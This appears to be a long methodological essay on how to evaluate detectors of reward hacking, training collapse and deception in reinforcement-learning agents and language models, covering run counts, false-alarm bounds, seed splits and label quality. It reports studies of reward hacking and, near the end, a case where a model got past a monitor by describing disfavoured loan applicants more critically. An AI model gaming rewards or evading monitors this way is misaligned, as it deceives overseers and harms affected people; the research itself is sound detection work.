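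Testing several detectors requires more runs. If researchers test seven detectors, each by comparing one group of five runs with another group of five, and divide the 0.05 significance level by seven to correct for multiple tests, even perfect separation between the groups is no longer significant.

Healthy runs set a different limit. If a detector has a false alarm rate of *f*, the probability that it stays silent on *n* independent healthy runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the highest false alarm rate still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

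upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Healthy runs, no alarms | Upper bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that raises no alarms on five healthy runs could thus still fire on almost half of all healthy runs. A single false alarm raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate sharply, and researchers then need 93 healthy runs to keep it at 5%. These figures assume that the researchers chose the detector's threshold using other runs.

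The two limits can give very different impressions of the same study. With five runs of each kind and perfect separation, the permutation test gives p = 0.008, which is good evidence that the detector's score is related to the label. But the false alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, and someone who plans to stop training whenever the detector fires needs to know that.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the miss rate when the detector catches every bad run. In that case *n* is the number of bad runs, which may be small even in a large study. If 2 of 30 runs learn to hack and the detector catches both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%.

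### What researchers recommend and what they do

Deep reinforcement learning researchers first became concerned about the number of runs when comparing algorithms. Henderson and colleagues found a significant difference between two groups of five identically configured runs, and noted that papers often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few. They suggested power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study is to detect a real difference of a given size, but did not recommend a specific number of runs.

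Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied this question on the same simulated robot, HalfCheetah. They first produced a false positive by comparing two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, which differed with a p-value of 0.031. They then compared two versions of an algorithm that explore differently. With five runs of each, the average returns differed by 1,382 points, but the p-value was 0.10. They calculated that a comparison with five runs of each would miss a real difference that large 51% of the time, and one with ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time. When they trained ten of each, the p-value was 0.0037.

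The number of runs needed also depends on the statistical test. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them, so any significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, a test based on bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the runs, gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. They advise against this test with fewer than 20 runs.

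They also recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot study, because small pilots tend to underestimate the spread between runs, which makes the main study too small. In one of their examples, a researcher with an unlucky five-run pilot would plan 7 runs per group when 17 were needed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) suggests that fewer runs can be enough. It proposes resampling the runs separately within each task and calculating one score across all tasks. The resulting confidence intervals were good with ten runs per task, but too narrow with three. Part of the improvement comes from having many tasks. Researchers who test a detector in a single configuration have no other tasks to combine, so the more cautious advice from Colas and colleagues suits them better.

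The number of runs varies widely between studies. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained four or five language models per condition. Bu and colleagues had 64 runs on Walker2d. According to Sahu and Pandey, reinforcement learning results for agents that operate computers usually come from a single run or a handful, though they give examples and no systematic count.

To illustrate the risk, they combined a published improvement of 7.7 percentage points with the run-to-run variation on their own hardest task. With that much variation, a comparison of single runs would point in the wrong direction 33 to 44% of the time, so a reader can't judge such a result without knowing how much the runs vary. The calculation doesn't show that the published improvement was false, because they did not rerun that experiment and other agents may vary less.

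### When more runs changed the result

Sahu and Pandey wrongly concluded from too few runs that training could not correct the agent's error. An earlier draft of their paper reported 0 successes in 14 across four attempts to train the agent to click the remote-jobs filter.

They later repeated one of the training methods with five seeds and tested each agent on 21 decisions from new episodes. The success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so a method that often works can still produce a zero like the earlier one.

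With ten runs, the results seemed to form two clusters, one near 0.09 and the other near 0.80. If so, few runs score near the average. A test for more than one cluster gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. With the first five runs alone, the p-value was 0.38. Three of the ten runs scored below 0.10. If 30% of all runs fail like this, a five-run study has a 17% chance of including no failures.

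The mean success rate over the five seeds was 0.53, with a reported 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63. This interval is too narrow for a claim about new runs because it treats all 105 combinations of run and decision as independent observations. The five success rates imply a within-run correlation of about 0.5, so the 105 combinations carry about as much information as nine independent ones. A standard interval calculated from the five run averages would range from about 0.05 to 1. Four of the five trained agents clearly exceeded the untrained agent's success rate of 0.05, so the method can work, but five runs give little information about its average success. For their ten runs, Sahu and Pandey report a much wider interval of 0.19 to 0.81 for an average that excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

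The number of runs needed depends partly on the claim. By one estimate, five runs or fewer are enough to show that a correction works better than no training. Showing that one error is easier to correct than another, when the success rates are 0.71 and 0.53, would take about 46 runs for each error.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, describe a detector that looked promising on one run. They trained a world model for a simulated lunar lander. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and a planner used it to try out actions before choosing one. In some runs, the planner's landings improved and later collapsed as training continued, even though the world model's predictions on recorded data kept improving. The researchers wanted to predict this collapse without running the planner.

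Their candidate, the Reward Observability Fraction, measures how much the model's reward estimate depends on parts of its internal state that the next observations can reveal. On the first run, the measure's rank correlation with the planner's return was −0.71, and the first version of the paper claimed that the measure could identify good checkpoints.

That run had 100 checkpoints, each tested on 20 episodes, so the correlation was calculated from 2,000 episodes. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, and two quantities that both drift during training will often correlate even if they are unrelated. In further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, with positive and negative values among both collapsing and healthy runs. The timing did not replicate either. The signal turned about 60 epochs (passes through the training data) before the planner's return did in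 the first run, but 90 to 155 epochs after it in the other runs where the researchers could check.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then used the 19 runs they had to settle on a detector that fired when the signal dropped more than 0.05 below its earlier peak. On 13 later runs, it caught two of nine collapses and raised one false alarm. They also searched 108 other candidate signals across 17 runs, but none passed a permutation test that accounted for the search. The best candidate had an absolute correlation of 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of performance were only −0.17 and −0.09. They withdrew their original claim.

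Their runs also show that a seed number does not fully identify a run. With the same seed, data and settings, the planner collapsed when they trained the world model on one type of graphics card but not on another.

The main result of *Shallow Beliefs*, by contrast, held under a stricter analysis. Jose and Stastny tested whether a language model would stay well behaved in other situations if it read documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable before it learned to hack. They trained models with and without these documents on coding tasks with loopholes, then scored them for broader misalignment, such as blackmail or deception. The models that had read the documents scored as more misaligned.

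Jose and Stastny calculated the error bars in their main figure from evaluation samples pooled across runs, which they note can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduced each run to a single score and repeated the comparison. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value was 1/126, or about 0.008.

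This p-value is the lowest possible with nine runs divided that way, and it would have been the same if the groups had been much further apart. It rose to 0.016, or two divisions in 126, when the researchers left out one evaluation. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. All the runs used one pretrained model and one training environment, so the result is untested on others.

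### Whether each agent has the property

Training more agents helps test a detector only if researchers know which of them have the property. The coin and maze experiments showed that researchers can't tell this from the training recipe alone. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, some agents trained on tasks with loopholes never learned to exploit them. Methods meant to prevent hacking can be just as inconsistent, with hacking staying near zero for one seed and appearing in around half of the responses for another.

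*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* shows how much agents trained the same way can differ. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes with two new objects. Given a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, which suggests they had learned to follow colour, but several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

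This is probably because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find the yellow line through either colour channel and earn the same reward in training. When the researchers replaced the textured maze backgrounds with black and trained 100 new agents, they split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Labelling all 100 agents "follows colour" or "follows shape" because they had the same training would have been wrong for many of them.

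Wrong labels distort a detector's measured error rates. Suppose researchers train 50 agents with a recipe meant to produce a hidden objective and label all 50 as having it, but 10 never acquire it. A perfect detector would fire on 40 and appear to have a detection rate of 80%, while a detector that only recognises the training recipe would get a perfect score.

Researchers therefore need to give every agent the behavioural test described earlier for controls. With 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the evaluation can't explain the wide differences between agents. Some agents will still have no clear preference, so researchers need a rule for handling them. In the maze study, agents on their way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of mazes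 counted as a full preference for it.

Some types of agent may be too rare to appear in a study. The same researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining competent. A study would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one agent of a type that occurs once in 500 runs. With 100 runs, it would have that chance only for types that make up at least 3% of agents.

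## Which runs may set the threshold, and which may test it?

Training many agents doesn't help if researchers use the same agents to tune the detector and to test it. Suppose they raise the threshold until none of their 30 healthy runs triggers an alarm, and then report no false alarms in 30 runs. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, calls this kind of finding "a definition, not a result". The 9.5% bound from the earlier table doesn't apply, because the threshold was chosen to rule out false alarms on those runs.

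### Exploration, calibration, test and fresh seeds

To avoid this, researchers can give every seed one of four roles before they look at its outcome.

| Role | What researchers may do with these runs | What a good score on them means |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Plot anything, try any signal, revise the label | The idea is worth pursuing |
| Calibration | Fit the detector and set its window and threshold | The detector can fit these runs |
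| Test | Score the finished detector | It works on other runs of this configuration |
| Fresh | Train them after fixing every choice, then score | The same, and the runs can't have influenced the design |

Exploration and calibration runs both shape the detector, so neither can test it. A program can repeat the calibration procedure, but exploration involves looking at plots and dropping ideas, and nobody can list all of those choices afterwards.

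If a detector does badly on its test runs and researchers change it in response, those runs become calibration runs for the new version, which then needs other runs to test it. Test runs that exist while researchers are still making decisions can also influence those decisions. Someone may have seen their learning curves or left out a run that looked broken. Researchers can avoid this problem by running fresh seeds after the detector is final, so that nobody can tune it to them.

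Overfitting to particular random seeds is a problem in other fields too. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) demonstrates it with a program that solves logic problems. An automatic tuner adjusted the program's settings on a single problem, so only the random seed differed between tuning and testing. With one seed per evaluation, the tuner quickly found settings that did very well on that seed but not on 1,000 others. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that a reinforcement learning agent's best settings can depend strongly on the tuning seed. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and note that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for each.

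*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark it examined but barely changed the ranking of the models, as long as all of them had the same advantage. Reused runs might therefore be enough to identify the best of several detectors. The finding doesn't justify using them to estimate a false alarm rate, which depends on the score itself rather than the ranking. It also doesn't apply when researchers tune only their own detector on the test runs and not the competing ones.

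### Leave-one-seed-out scoring

Setting aside a separate test group is expensive when a study has only 30 runs. Leave-one-seed-out scoring lets every run serve in both roles, though never at the same time:

1. Set aside all the data from one seed.
2. Fit the detector on the remaining seeds, including any scaling of the features and any threshold.
3. Score the seed that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every seed, then calculate the AUROC from the collected scores.

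All the data from one seed has to go in the same set, either fitting or test. Suppose there are five hacking and five honest agents, each trained from a different seed, with 100 trajectories per agent. If researchers put a random 80% of the 1,000 trajectories in the fitting set, every agent appears in both sets. If one hacking agent always turns left at the start, a flexible detector can learn that left turns mean hacking and correctly label that agent's remaining trajectories. By learning such quirks for each agent, the detector could score perfectly and still be useless on an eleventh. Leave-one-seed-out scoring reveals this problem because the detector is never fitted on the agent it is scoring.

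The study of Walker2d and Ant by Bu and colleagues contains 612 run records, but 67 of them replay or continue another run with the same task, settings and seed. A random split of the records could therefore use the same run both to set the threshold and to test it. The study's rule for finding duplicates also misses some, such as short runs that repeat the first 30,000 steps of longer ones. Runs that branch off from a shared checkpoint cause a similar problem, so researchers should keep all the branches on the same side of the split.

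Leave-one-seed-out scoring has its own bias, which pushes useless detectors below chance. The guard in the study by Bu and colleagues stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs. Setting aside a stopped run leaves 30 stopped runs among the other 63, or 47.6%, while setting aside a survivor leaves 31, or 49.2%. A detector with no useful information tends to predict the proportion of stopped runs among those it was fitted on, so it gives stopped runs slightly lower scores than survivors. If it predicted exactly that proportion, its AUROC would be 0.

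Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested this on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a detector, averaged 0.23. They correct for this by removing from each fitting set one random run with the opposite label to the held-out run. In the Walker2d example, the detector would always learn from 30 stopped runs and 32 survivors.

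Like refitting on shuffled labels, the method accounts only for the steps that researchers repeat each time. If they chose a time window by looking at all the runs, only later runs can test that choice.

### An early warning for exploding reward estimates

Bu and colleagues did collect later runs. Most of their agents learn with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the future reward an action will bring. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so errors can compound until the estimates grow without limit.

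The researchers deliberately made this failure common by using very wide networks, with 2,048 units per layer, and leaving out the normalisation that usually stabilises them. In the two configurations where they tested the detector, Walker2d and Ant, the agent made four learning updates per environment step.

The label comes from the guard, which stops a run when the critic's loss exceeds 10⁸, when the average size of its estimates, |Q|, exceeds 10⁶, or when either is no longer finite. Bu and colleagues call such a run "flagged". A flag is a poor measure of how well the robot walks. No Ant run earned a positive return within 80,000 steps, whether or not the guard flagged it. When they instead defined failure as a large drop in return, the detector could not predict it on Walker2d.

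A run that reaches 80,000 steps without a flag is *right-censored*, meaning that any failure would come later, at an unknown time. This matters because the estimates in 30 of the 33 unflagged Walker2d runs were still climbing towards the end.

The choice of cut-off also affects the score. On Walker2d, the AUROC was 0.956 for flags by step 40,000, when the guard had flagged only three runs, and 0.780 for flags by step 80,000. Bu and colleagues therefore also report Harrell's C, which needs no cut-off and allows for censored runs. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the detector correctly predicts which run fails first, and it was 0.783 on Walker2d and 0.983 on Ant.

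The detector fits a straight line to the logarithm of |Q| over the five to ten log records after step 5,000 and up to step 15,000, and uses the slope as its score. The earliest flag came after step 33,000, so the window always ended well before a failure. In flagged Walker2d runs, the estimates grew by a median factor of 122 between step 15,000 and the point where the guard stopped the run.

Leave-one-seed-out scoring gave these results for several signals read at step 15,000:

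| Signal | AUROC on Walker2d (64 runs) | AUROC on Ant (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the estimates | 0.780 (95% interval 0.655 to 0.885) | 0.978 (0.926 to 1.000) |
| Size of the estimates (logarithm) | 0.788 | 0.974 |
| Fall in the critic's effective rank since learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow, because Bu and colleagues resampled the finished scores without refitting the detector each time.

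Dormant units are neurons that have stopped responding, and other researchers use them as a warning sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. Without fitting, dormancy had an AUROC of 0.530 on Walker2d and 0.431 on Ant, which is close to chance. Its leave-one-seed-out scores were 0.381 and 0.372, but the bias of that scoring method can explain most of the shortfall below chance, so they are weak evidence that dormancy predicts survival. The same bias slightly lowered the growth rate's scores, which were 0.807 and 0.996 without fitting.

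The log of |Q| at step 15,000 did as well as its growth rate. All runs of a configuration start from similar values, so the size at that step mostly reflects how fast the estimates have grown. On Walker2d, the correlation between the two was 0.988. The results show that the critic's early estimates can serve as a warning, but because size and growth rate are so closely linked, Bu and colleagues don't claim that the rate matters more.

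### What happened on later runs

Bu and colleagues chose the time window on the first 32 Walker2d seeds and kept it for all later runs, including a second Walker2d group, the Ant runs, the seeds for a live test and a further Walker2d group. The table gives the AUROC of the growth rate itself, with no fitting, for each Walker2d group.

| Walker2d group | Runs | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
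| First group, used to choose the window | 32 | 0.875 (0.722 to 0.992) |
| Second group | 32 | 0.723 (0.531 to 0.891) |
| Seeds for the live test | 28 | 0.749 (0.545 to 0.920) |
| Ordinary critics in a later comparison | 32 | 0.714 (0.518 to 0.875) |

Every later group scored lower than the first, though all three stayed above chance. The last group is especially useful because the researchers trained it on different computers.

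It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the choice of window. The intervals overlap, so some of the drop could be chance. Three other windows scored between 0.754 and 0.811 across the first two groups, compared with 0.780 for the chosen one, so the exact window seems to matter little. But a signal noticed because it did well on one group will tend to do less well on the next, even if nobody adjusts the window. For anyone training another Walker2d agent, the later scores of 0.71 to 0.75 are a better guide than the headline 0.780, which includes the first group.

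### From a ranking to a decision

The researchers also used the detector to stop runs early. Their controller ends a run at step 15,000 if the growth rate is above a threshold. Stopping a run that the guard would have flagged saves the steps between step 15,000 and the flag, while stopping any other run counts as a loss of all 80,000 steps. They chose the threshold that saves the most steps on the calibration runs.

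Bu and colleagues tested the controller on the 64 Walker2d runs by dividing them into eight groups and setting the threshold for each group using the other seven. The controller correctly stopped 22 runs, wrongly stopped 6 and missed 9 that it should have stopped, giving a detection rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 18%. It saved a net 444,109 steps, or 9.9% of the computing the runs would otherwise have used. A perfect controller would have saved about three times as much.

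This saving depends on a narrow range of thresholds. The best threshold in hindsight corresponds to growth of about 46% per thousand steps. Lowering it by 5% turned the saving on the same 64 runs into a loss of 152,449 steps, because each false alarm wastes 80,000 steps and a few extra ones outweigh the benefit. The saving also depends on how researchers divide the runs. Across 200 random divisions, it never exceeded 444,109 steps and once fell to 72,581.

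For the live test, Bu and colleagues set the threshold using all 64 runs and trained agents on fresh seeds. They trained agents twice on 21 of these seeds, once with the controller and once without. Two runs with the same seed and settings are identical on the same machine, so the uncontrolled run shows how a run stopped by the controller would have continued. The controller saved 130,085 steps on these pairs, about a quarter of what a perfect controller would have saved. Applied to the logs of all 28 uncontrolled fresh runs, the same threshold would have saved 252,389 steps.

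These results used many calibration runs. To test the controller with fewer, the researchers repeatedly drew calibration seeds at random from the 64 and applied the resulting threshold to the rest.

| Calibration seeds | Median steps saved per remaining run | Draws with no net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,531 | 34% |
| 16 | 3,116 | 23% |
| 32 | 4,901 | 19% |
| 48 | 5,982 | 24% |
| 56 | 7,702 | 29% |

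The median saving tripled as the number of calibration seeds rose from 8 to 56. The share of draws with no saving rises again at the bottom of the table, probably because few runs remain to score. With 56 calibration seeds, only eight runs are left, so a single false alarm loses 10,000 steps per run. When a study has a fixed number of runs, using more of them to set the threshold makes the test of that threshold less precise.

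Calibration also takes computing time. The 64 labelled runs took about 4.5 million steps, and at 7,702 steps saved per run, recovering them would take another 584 runs of the same configuration. The controller does save steps on fresh seeds, but calibrating it is worthwhile only for someone who trains the same kind of agent hundreds of times.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a similar effect when researchers choose an agent's settings. Conclusions varied more when researchers chose the settings with three seeds than with 100, even though each simulated experiment then used 250 seeds for evaluation. Using more test runs gives a more precise estimate of how a threshold performs, but doesn't improve a badly chosen threshold.

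### When two healthy runs set the threshold

Wang's study shows how badly a threshold can fail when it is calibrated on very few seeds. The study covers further training of a language model, without reinforcement learning. Its monitor tracks five measures of how the model's internal activity spreads over different directions, and raises an alarm if any of them rises or falls too far.

Wang trained the model with three seeds and split each run into four branches after 300 healthy steps. One branch continued normally, one used too high a learning rate, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one switched to mathematics problems. For each seed in turn, Wang set the thresholds on the healthy branches of the other two seeds and tested the monitor on all four branches of the remaining one.

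The monitor caught all three kinds of damage for every seed, within 10 to 60 steps, but it also fired on the healthy branch for every seed, after 60, 460 and 450 steps. If Wang had set the thresholds on all three healthy branches and reported results on the same branches, the monitor would have had no false alarms and looked far more reliable.

The false alarms arose because healthy seeds differ from one another by more than the noise within any one of them. The monitor adds up deviations over time, so even a small constant difference between seeds can eventually cross the threshold. Two calibration runs are too few to show how large such differences can be. Each of the monitor's ten one-sided tests needed a false alarm rate of at most 0.5% to keep the overall rate at 5%. But with two healthy runs, the observed rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and even no alarms on either run is consistent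 with a true rate of up to 78%. Wang also simulated 12 channels of pure noise with thresholds that gave no alarms on two calibration series. At least one channel raised an alarm on new noise 98.5% of the time.

After seeing these failures, Wang tried measuring each branch relative to its own value at the split. This removed the false alarm for one seed, but the other two healthy branches still triggered the monitor. Wang reports this change separately from the planned analysis.

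The held-out branches also allowed a comparison with a simpler monitor, an alarm based on the model's prediction error on a fixed set of texts. That alarm never fired on a healthy branch, and the more elaborate monitor detected the damage earlier in only one of nine cases, by ten steps.

### When test runs lose their independence

In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) studied self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels. Kakati generated images from known factors, such as shape and energy, to measure when a network became worse at representing them, and tested whether alarms based on signals that need no labels would reveal the decline. Of the 41 runs used to test the alarms, 28 declined, and Kakati scored the alarms' timing on 26 of these.

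Kakati first compared each run with its own early training, between epochs 30 and 60. But 7 of the 26 declines began in that period, so the baselines for those runs could already include the decline that the alarm was meant to detect. To avoid this, Kakati then compared each run with separate control runs that had not declined. Kakati reports designing this second procedure after seeing the results of the first.

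By then, the 41 runs had influenced the design, so they could no longer independently test the second procedure. The conclusion still holds, because choosing the best results afterwards tends to make detectors look too good. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen this way, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. If the second procedure had caught 24 of the 26 declines, Kakati would have needed new runs to support the claim.

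After inspecting 131 runs, Kakati fixed the rule for when a decline begins and applied it unchanged to 16 later runs. The thresholds were less well supported, since they came from four control runs per network type, all trained on images with a different distribution of shapes. Several of the most successful signals also raised alarms in five to seven of the 13 runs that had not declined.

A positive result needs stronger safeguards. In *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026) looked for an early sign of which agents would do well under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm. Their signal measures how evenly neurons switch on and off over a fixed set of inputs. They trained 390 agents, using ten seeds for each of 13 learning rates on three tasks, and read the signal after 10% of training. They counted an agent as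 successful if it finished in the top 20% for its task.

Their most selective rule combined this signal with early return and kept 11 runs, nine of them successful. This gives the best precision, 0.82, but with 11 runs the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.98. The researchers corrected for the number of rules they compared, but they used the same 390 runs for every comparison and did not test this rule on fresh seeds. The interval therefore doesn't account for their singling out this rule because it had the highest precision.

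The 390 agents also had different learning rates, so a signal could do well by revealing which agents had a bad one. A rule that picks runs by learning rate alone would be a useful comparison, since the researchers knew the learning rates before training began, but they did not include one. Bu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking runs that differed only in their seed.

### What new seeds cannot test

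Fresh seeds only test a detector on more agents of the same kind, so they don't show whether it works with another algorithm, task or network. The study by Bu and colleagues gives examples of all three.

The researchers tried the same growth signal on Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), an algorithm closely related to SAC. On 31 Walker2d runs, the AUROC was 0.630 (interval 0.386 to 0.859), and the controller lost 81,365 steps even with thresholds set on TD3 runs. The interval includes both chance and good performance, so the result doesn't show that TD3 failures are unpredictable. The researchers also made more updates per environment step for TD3, so the algorithm was not the only difference from the SAC runs.

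Thresholds did not carry over well between tasks either. The best threshold for Ant was about 19% lower than the one for Walker2d. It stopped 57 of 64 Walker2d runs and lost 688,153 steps. The Walker2d threshold stopped only four runs on Ant, all correctly, but caught just 36% of the failures. On Hopper, a one-legged robot trained with more updates per step, only one of the five runs it stopped was a real failure. A ranking can therefore work on two tasks even though no single threshold suits both.

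Adjusting the threshold to each new group of runs doesn't solve the problem. Bu and colleagues tested a label-free rule that stops any run whose growth rate is above the 75th percentile of the other runs. It saved steps on Walker2d and Ant, where at least a third of the runs failed. On three tasks where the guard flagged none of 40 runs, the rule still stopped 12, because some runs will always grow faster than the rest.

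Runs with smaller networks may contain no failures to detect. Bu and colleagues trained 24 Walker2d agents with a standard width of 256 units, smaller batches and 16 updates per step. The guard flagged none of them within 40,000 steps, but it flagged all ten agents with the large networks at the same update ratio. The small networks could reveal false alarms but not missed failures, so testing the detection rate would require settings where some of them fail.

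A good average over several tasks can hide a failure on one of them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a signal for language-model agents that make several attempts at the same household task in a text-based simulation. The signal measures how much the attempts differ after a few steps and predicts whether they will all end with the same reward. Its median AUROC over six types of task was 0.76, but the individual values ranged from 0.48, about chance, to a perfect 1.00. Some of that spread may be luck, since there were only 100 groups of attempts in total. A user with one type of task would still need to test the signal on it before relying on the median.

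Agents trained with the detector's output in their reward are another separate population, because training can favour whatever keeps the detector from firing, whether or not the agent still has the property.

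## How do we know which alarms were right, and what does reading the errors add?

The error rates in the previous sections assume that the cases were correctly labelled as having the property or not. Fresh seeds don't help if the labels are wrong, because a detector that makes the same mistakes as the labels will score well on every run.

### Where labels come from

| Source of the label | What can go wrong |
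|---|---|
| The objective that researchers built into the agent | The agent learns a different objective |
| An exploit planted in the environment | The agent never uses it, or finds another one that nobody planted |
| A held-out test that the agent could not see | An honest mistake fails it, and a hack can pass it |
| Expert readers | They overlook subtle hacks, or disagree about what the designer wanted |
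| Other detectors | They share blind spots with the detector under test |

Researchers can be most certain of an agent's objective when they program its decision rule by hand, because they can read the objective in the code. When they train an agent, they control only the reward, and the coin and maze experiments showed that one reward can produce agents with different objectives.

Held-out tests suit tasks where success is easy to check, such as programming. An agent that can see the tests may write a program that just hard-codes the expected answers. This program passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones, but a genuine attempt with a bug can do the same. An agent that tampers with the visible tests and also solves the problem passes both sets. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives programming agents easy opportunities to cheat, combines held-out tests with a language-model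 judge and a check for edited test files.

Expert readers can recognise a hack that nobody planned for, which a planted exploit or a fixed test cannot reveal. But reading is slow, and knowing the detector's score may bias the readers.

### Why strategic deception is hard to label

For some properties, none of these sources gives a confident label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue this about strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An AI system is strategically deceptive when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something, so researchers need to know what the system believes and wants, as well as what it did, to apply the label.

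The paper explains the difficulty with three examples. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect intending it. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and only the bluff is strategic.

Smith and colleagues give one example from reinforcement learning. A language model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the loan decisions. The training reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because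 the task is so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question. Until then, nobody can say whether a deception detector should fire in this case.

Role-play creates a second ambiguity. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial as a scene from a story, describing the agent's posture and gaze. MASK's rules would count this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it very often named an AI researcher or engineer, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users.

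A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas with the MASK characters, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt did change Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a test set that labels it a lie is wrong.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem, including some that other researchers have proposed:

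- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deception.** Researchers can get models to say false things more easily than they can get them to deceive strategically. They still have to establish what the model believes, and fiction remains ambiguous.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** A stated plan to deceive is strong evidence. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so the test can't distinguish a deception detector from one that recognises deceptive wording.
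- **Train a known belief into the model.** Researchers can fine-tune a model on documents that present a falsehood as fact. This sometimes fails, especially when the falsehood is implausible, so they must check the belief by the same methods as before.
- **Study agents in more natural settings.** An action that contradicts what an agent says is better evidence of its beliefs than another statement. However, natural behaviour has many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.
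- **Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises.** It may well do so, but without confident examples of strategic deception nobody can check.

The argument shows that a high score on the existing test sets can't establish that deception detectors work, though they may still work. This is less of a problem for properties that researchers define by behaviour. For example, they can check records to see whether an agent edited a test file, even if its reason is unclear.

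When the reason for a behaviour matters, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and seeing how the behaviour changes. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit becomes the better explanation. Researchers could similarly change what an agent has been told about its monitor and check whether the agent adapts.

### When detectors label their own test set

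Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, used both expert labels and labels from the detectors. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms, with ten seeds per configuration. They used six detectors for different types of reward hacking, one of which compared the agent's reward with a separate measure of success at the task.

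Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. Expert labels for the other 13,091 would have cost too much, so the researchers counted an episode as hacking if at least three of the six detectors fired. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives more of the results from the larger set.

| Claim | Where the labels came from |
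|---|---|
| Precision of 78.4%, detection rate of 81.7%, AUROC of 0.808 | Experts |
| The combined detector beats general methods for spotting anomalies | Experts |
| Agents hacked in 21.3% of episodes | Experts |
| Agents hacked in 23.7% of episodes | Mostly agreement among the detectors |
| The rate was 31.2% in Atari games and 18.4% in simulated robot tasks | Mostly agreement among the detectors |

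Scoring the detectors on the larger set would be circular. A combined detector that fires when three of its six parts agree would match every label in it, even if all six parts picked episodes at random. Akter and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate detection performance only from the expert labels. Shihab and colleagues also warn that hacking rates from the larger set may be "optimistically biased due to circular labeling".

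The similar hacking rates, 21.3% and 23.7%, don't show that the detectors' labels are right, because two methods can flag the same share of episodes and disagree about which ones.

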